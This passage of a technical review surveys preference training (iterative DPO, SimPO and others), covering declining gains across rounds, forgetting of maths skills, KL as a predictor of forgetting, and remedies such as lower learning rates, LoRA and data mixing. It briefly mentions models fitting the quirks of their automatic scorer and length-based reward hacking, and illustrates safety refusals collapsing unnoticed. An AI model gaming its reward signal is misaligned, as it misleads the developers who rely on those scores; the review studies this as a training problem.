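| *TPMM-DPO*, plain iterative DPO | 3 | peak of 28.7% in round 2, then 23.4% |
| *Bootstrapping Language Models* | 3 | length-controlled win rate fell in round 3 |
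| *BideDPO* | 4 | best in round 3, slightly worse in round 4 |
| *Faithful Activation Verbalization* | up to 6 | reconstruction improved, but repetition grew |

In the runs where gains reversed, they did so in the third or fourth round. The count is a little misleading because the models in *Bootstrapping Language Models* had already had one stage of DPO, so their third round was their fourth stage. Several of the runs that look stable ended before the point where others declined.

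The proposed explanations mostly concern the data. *BideDPO* suggests that the model begins to fit the quirks of its automatic scorer while its own outputs, its only training data, become less varied. *Bootstrapping Language Models* used the same prompts in every round and suggests that new ones might help. Xiong and colleagues used new prompts each round, and Yuan and colleagues generated theirs. This is consistent with that idea but doesn't test it.

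*TPMM-DPO* tests the choice of reference model. In round 3, plain iterative DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 23.4%. Using the average of earlier models as the reference raised it to 31.6%, and merging them with learned weights raised it to 38.8%. An average of past models lies between a fixed reference and a fully reset one, so the policy can change while staying partly tied to its earlier versions. This is good evidence that a reference model can help prevent decline across rounds, although win rates don't measure how far each policy drifted.

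In the runs that kept improving, developers also used ordinary restraints such as low learning rates and regular checkpoint tests. Yuan and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ during each round. Every 200 steps, they had Claude 2, which played no part in labelling the data, compare the model's answers with those from the previous checkpoint. Xiong and colleagues tested a checkpoint every 50 steps and usually found the best one between steps 150 and 600. They used a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ because at 10⁻⁶ their model's reasoning collapsed after only a few steps. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* also chose its final model by validation performance instead of taking the last round.

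## Which abilities are lost, and what predicts the loss?

Forgetting is a separate problem from reward hacking. A model may give excellent chat answers but get worse at other tasks, such as maths, and neither the training loss nor a chat benchmark shows the decline.

### Maths suffers most

Meng and colleagues gave four models six standard tests before and after preference training with nine methods. Scores fell most on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The table shows the percentage of these problems each model solved.

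| Method | Mistral-Base | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Base | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.1 | 40.5 | 46.3 | 68.7 |
| DPO | 21.8 | 40.3 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO with length correction | 18.1 | 37.0 | 39.3 | 43.9 |
| IPO | 27.1 | 39.4 | 22.7 | 58.2 |
| KTO | 38.5 | 38.8 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| SimPO | 22.2 | 35.3 | 31.5 | 50.7 |
| RRHF | 4.8 | 37.8 | 44.3 | 66.1 |
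| SLiC-HF | 33.7 | 39.7 | 48.8 | 66.6 |
| CPO | 33.1 | 38.7 | 46.9 | 67.4 |
| ORPO | 42.2 | 36.9 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

The length correction targets a known form of hacking, but it did not reduce forgetting. In three of the four settings, the model that used it was worse at maths than the one trained with plain DPO.

The last four methods include a supervised loss term, and models trained with them mostly kept their maths ability. Several of these methods improved the Base models' maths. Other models had written the preferred responses used to train the Base models, so imitating those responses may have taught some maths. The Instruct models, which trained on their own responses, lost about one to four points under all four methods. A supervised term doesn't always preserve maths ability, since RRHF almost wiped it out in Mistral-Base.

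Other abilities held up better. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, never fell by more than 2.7 points. Commonsense reasoning usually improved, and DPO raised Mistral-Base's score on TruthfulQA from 40.4% to 53.1%. These gains can hide losses when scores are averaged. SimPO raised Llama-3-Base's average over the six tests from 62.3% to 63.4%, even though its maths score fell by almost 15 points.

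Meng and colleagues suspect that likelihood displacement contributes to the loss, because changing one token can make a maths solution wrong. But the loss isn't inevitable. Gemma-2-9B-it scored 87.4% on GSM8K before preference training, 88.5% after DPO and 88.0% after SimPO. Its MMLU score fell by only half a point with either method.

The skills a model learns late in training may be the easiest to lose. Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, trained finished chat models on new documents. Skills that had improved most between the pretrained and the finished model, such as maths, coding and following instructions, fell the most, and the correlation between gain and loss was about 0.9. General knowledge hardly changed. Llama-3-Instruct's results look similar, but Padmanabhan and colleagues used next-token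 prediction, not preference pairs.

### Lost knowledge or a changed way of answering?

A lower score doesn't always mean the model has lost the underlying ability. Meng and colleagues tested a SimPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with two evaluation tools, one of which puts five solved examples in the prompt.

| Test | Before SimPO | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 67.1% | 66.5% |
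| MMLU, no examples | 61.7% | 54.9% |
| GSM8K, five examples | 68.7% | 55.7% |
| GSM8K, no examples | 78.5% | 57.4% |

The knowledge loss almost disappears when the prompt contains examples, so much of it probably comes from a change in how the model answers. The maths loss is large with or without examples.

Adding a supervised term to this run raised the five-example GSM8K score from 55.7% to 64.1%, but cut the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 53.7% to 41.4%.

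### Keeping maths without a reference model

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *SimPER*, propose a loss with no reference model, supervised term, β or margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPER}} = -\exp(\bar s_w) + \exp(\bar s_l)$$

Here *s̄* is again the average log-probability per token, so exp(*s̄*) is a typical token's probability. The gradient pushes on each response's *s̄* in proportion to that probability. If a typical token has a probability of 0.4 in the preferred response and 0.1 in the rejected one, the upward push is four times as strong as the downward one, whereas in SimPO the two are always equal. SimPER therefore pushes a rejected response down only weakly once it has become unlikely, which is when the squeezing effect does the most damage.

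The comparison covers the same four starting models and ten benchmarks, but has no scores from before preference training. SimPER's GSM8K results were almost 5 points higher than the starting scores from Meng and colleagues on both Base models, and within half a point of them on both Instruct models. Adding a reference model to SimPER lowered Llama-3-Base's score from 51.0% to 45.2%, so the reference model did not protect maths ability, at least with this loss function.

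The seven methods' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder knowledge test, differed by less than four points on every model, but their GSM8K scores differed by as much as 28. Every method scored below 10% on competition maths, so those scores are not very informative. The DPO scores for Mistral-Instruct on GSM8K and three other tests are probably a copying error, because they are identical to SimPO's and differ from those in Meng and colleagues' paper.

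### Losses that accuracy tests miss

None of these benchmarks measures calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Suppose a model answering two-choice questions gives its top answer a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time. If preference training widens the log-probability gap between the two answers by 3 nats, the model's confidence rises to 98%. Its top answer is the same, so its accuracy on a multiple-choice test stays at 70%.

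A loss of variety can also go unnoticed. A model that solves each maths problem on 30% of its attempts will solve a given problem at least once in ten independent attempts 97% of the time. If training makes it give the same answer on every attempt, and that answer is right for half the problems, its score on a single attempt rises from 30% to 50%, while its score over ten attempts falls from 97% to 50%. Judges who see one answer per prompt would prefer the trained model. Xiong and colleagues saw variety fall in iterative DPO when the KL penalty was weakest.

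### Does KL predict forgetting?

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) make the strongest case that online reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use with each method, without a KL penalty. They ran dozens of settings and tested each model on unrelated benchmarks. At the same score on the new task, the online models had forgotten much less.

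Shenfeld and colleagues then found that the best predictor of forgetting across methods was forward KL from the starting model, measured on prompts from the new task. A quadratic curve in this KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a toy problem with a small image classifier, and 71% for the language models. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34–58% in the toy problem. This matters for small learning rates because they limit weight movement directly and KL only indirectly.

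In the toy problem, the researchers also worked out which correct labels would move the classifier least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so the distribution the model learns seems to matter more than the algorithm.

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) also found that models trained online forget less, but KL was a weaker predictor of forgetting. KL, measured on 100 examples from the new task, had a correlation of 0.52 with forgetting on other tasks. The table shows some of the cases where KL predicted forgetting poorly.

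| Model and new task | Training | KL | Average loss on other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | supervised, own answers | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B, MMLU | supervised, a 70B model's answers | 9.2 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | supervised, own answers | 39.3 | 34.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MMLU | supervised, a 70B model's answers | 48.4 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic puzzles | online reinforcement learning | 70.6 | −0.6 |

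The last model had the highest KL in the table but forgot nothing. Differences in answer length may partly explain this, since sequence KL grows with length, but they are less likely to explain why, on the same task, the models with lower KL forgot more.

Padmanabhan and colleagues found a moderate positive correlation between KL and forgetting on one of their two datasets, but often a negative one on the other. Each correlation was based on only six data points. KL on the new task seems useful for telling very gentle training from very disruptive training, but it predicts forgetting poorly when two runs are close.

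None of these correlations comes from DPO-style training. Ahrabian and colleagues measured KL on their models' own answers and warned that drift could harm performance on other benchmarks, but left testing this to future work. Meng and colleagues tested other benchmarks but measured KL on stored responses.

### Pairs that other models wrote

Shenfeld and colleagues tested one offline preference method, training with a SimPO loss on science questions. GPT-4o's correct answers were the preferred responses, and another model's wrong answers were the rejected ones. This caused about as much forgetting as supervised training. An online method that used only correct answers did about as well as one that also learned from mistakes. They conclude that forgetting depends on whether the model wrote the training data, not on whether training makes bad answers less likely.

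This is worrying for anyone who trains on stored pairs from other models, but the experiment is a harsh test of SimPO. The learning rates ran from 10⁻⁵ to 9 × 10⁻⁵, 10 to 90 times the highest rate that Meng and colleagues chose. The paper's formula for the loss also omits SimPO's division by length.

Work on supervised training suggests why models forget when trained on text they didn't write. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that such text contains many tokens where the model confidently predicted a different one. Learning these tokens takes large updates, and skipping them almost eliminated forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained two models on text from Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3-14B-Base, which is from the same family, forgot much less than Gemma-3-12B-IT. A DPO loss also raises the probability of the preferred text, so preferred text from a poorly matched source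 could cause similar forgetting, though DPO usually raises that probability less strongly.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, supervised training on the starting model's own answers still caused severe forgetting, but forgetting was mild or absent when the model wrote new answers at the start of each epoch. This fits the good results of RAFT, which also refreshes its samples every round. Removing the KL penalty from online training made little difference in most settings, so fresh data did more than the penalty to reduce forgetting.

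The GSM8K table also fits this. DPO's largest maths loss, 19 points, was on Llama-3-Instruct, which had written both responses in every pair before training started. That model also had the highest maths score before training, which confounds the comparison with the Base models. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) takes a middle course: an oracle corrects the model's own answers, and the model trains on the corrections.

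### Is the learning rate to blame?

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, 2026) argue that much of the forgetting in these comparisons came from the training settings. They repeated two of the experiments with lower learning rates and smaller batches. On a tool-use task with Qwen2.5-7B, supervised training with these changes scored 1.0 point lower on the new task but kept 9.3 points more on older skills. On MMLU with Llama-3.1-8B, where Chen and colleagues had reported a loss of 38.5 points on other tasks, a different setting matched online training on the new task with essentially no forgetting.

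Chen and colleagues found that supervised training with a lower learning rate failed to reach the same score, but they tested only two rates in that comparison. Joshi and colleagues searched more widely. They found that an on-policy method also caused severe forgetting when they chose its settings only by performance on the new task, although it was less sensitive to the choice of settings. This is a serious objection to the claim that fresh data are necessary.

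Joshi and colleagues choose settings by adding the gain on the new task to the average change on older skills. All their evidence comes from fine-tuning on demonstrations, but the rule works equally well for preference training. The table applies this rule to Meng and colleagues' SimPO runs on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with AlpacaEval 2 as the new task and zero-shot GSM8K and MMLU as the older skills.

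| Learning rate | Chat gain | Average change on older skills | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | +12.8 | +0.2 | 13.0 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | +18.6 | −0.5 | 18.2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | +27.7 | −14.0 | 13.8 |

The combined rule picks the middle rate, though its equal weighting is arbitrary. A developer who can't accept any loss of maths ability could instead set a limit on forgetting and choose the rate with the best chat score within that limit, as Joshi and colleagues also suggest.

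*Thomson* (2026) found that supervised training quickly damaged general abilities, even with a broad mixture that included older data, while DPO was much more robust. It therefore dropped the separate supervised stage. DPO usually runs at a small fraction of the supervised learning rate, which may explain its robustness as much as its loss function does.

### How a low average hides a large change

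Even a perfect measurement of average KL can miss the loss that matters most. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is a dangerous request. Training changes the model's refusal rate on those requests from 99% to 1%, and causes a KL of 0.5 nats on every other prompt. Counting only whether the model refuses, the KL on a dangerous request is

$$0.99\log\frac{0.99}{0.01} + 0.01\log\frac{0.01}{0.99} \approx 4.5 \text{ nats}$$

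The average over all prompts is then 0.5004 nats instead of 0.5. No one would notice the difference, although the model has gone from almost always refusing to almost never refusing. A sample of 100 prompts would have only a 1% chance of including a dangerous request. Razin and colleagues saw refusal rates fall after DPO, so this kind of change can happen.

To predict the loss of an old skill, developers can measure KL on the prompts where that skill matters, but only if they think to check it. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), for example, computes forward KL on the retention tasks when it compares supervised and reinforcement learning.

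### Restricting or averaging the weights

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix *W*, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where *B* and *A* are thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns and the adapter has rank 16, training adjusts about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This restricts the directions in which the matrix can change, but not how far it can move in them. LoRA therefore puts no firm limit on KL.

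The evidence on LoRA here comes from fine-tuning rather than DPO. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that LoRA often reduced forgetting, but the model also learned less about the new documents. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that supervised training stays close to the starting model if it uses LoRA, or if the learning rate and duration are moderate. Without LoRA, raising a Mistral model's learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ seriously damaged its general abilities and made its safety decline faster. LoRA may well help DPO in the same way, but a developer would need to compare it with full training at equal chat quality, because the model could forget less simply by learning less.

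Another option is to average the trained weights with the starting weights. Near the starting point, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights have moved, so averaging should keep about half of the learned preference gap but only a quarter of the KL. For example, a run with a gap of 10 nats and a KL of 4 would end up with a gap of about 5 and a KL of about 1.

Stopping halfway through training would give the same result as averaging the starting and final weights equally if the weights had moved in a straight line at a steady pace. Averaging has the practical advantage of letting a developer test several mixtures after training. The approximation fails when the weights have moved far, and it doesn't show which skills will recover. *TPMM-DPO* averages past models only to create the reference model, and it doesn't measure forgetting.

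### Mixing in other data

Training only on new data does not reward a model for keeping its old behaviour. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves this for supervised learning in a simple model that mixes one old and one new distribution. The best fit to the new data gives the old distribution no weight, even though the model could represent both. If 20% of the training data came from the old distribution, the best fit would give that distribution a weight of 20%.

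Experiments on fine-tuning support the idea. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that mixing in pretraining data greatly reduced forgetting, and that text the model had generated itself worked just as well. A KL penalty on this older data worked better than ordinary next-token training on it. But Padmanabhan and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty to fine-tuning barely helped. The choice of text to apply the penalty to may explain the difference, because a penalty on new documents doesn't directly protect the model's answers to maths problems.

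Limited evidence suggests that preference training causes little loss of ability. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) first trained a model on new documents and then on preference pairs, half of which were general preference data. About nine tenths of the drop in the model's average score on six benchmarks came from the document stage, and about a tenth came from the preference stage. Other preference loss functions caused similarly small drops. The paper doesn't isolate how much the general data helped limit the drop, and an average over six benchmarks can hide a loss on one of them.

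General preference pairs also give a DPO loss more gaps to widen, so a KL penalty on the model's answers to older prompts would act more directly. HyPO's penalty needs no labels, so developers could apply it to any prompts they care about, including rare ones. In the refusal example, dangerous requests added only 0.0004 nats to the average KL. If they made up 5% of the prompts in the penalty, the same change would add 0.2 nats, which is enough to influence training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* reports that in supervised training, mixing in a small portion of the earlier safety data helped preserve the model's safety.
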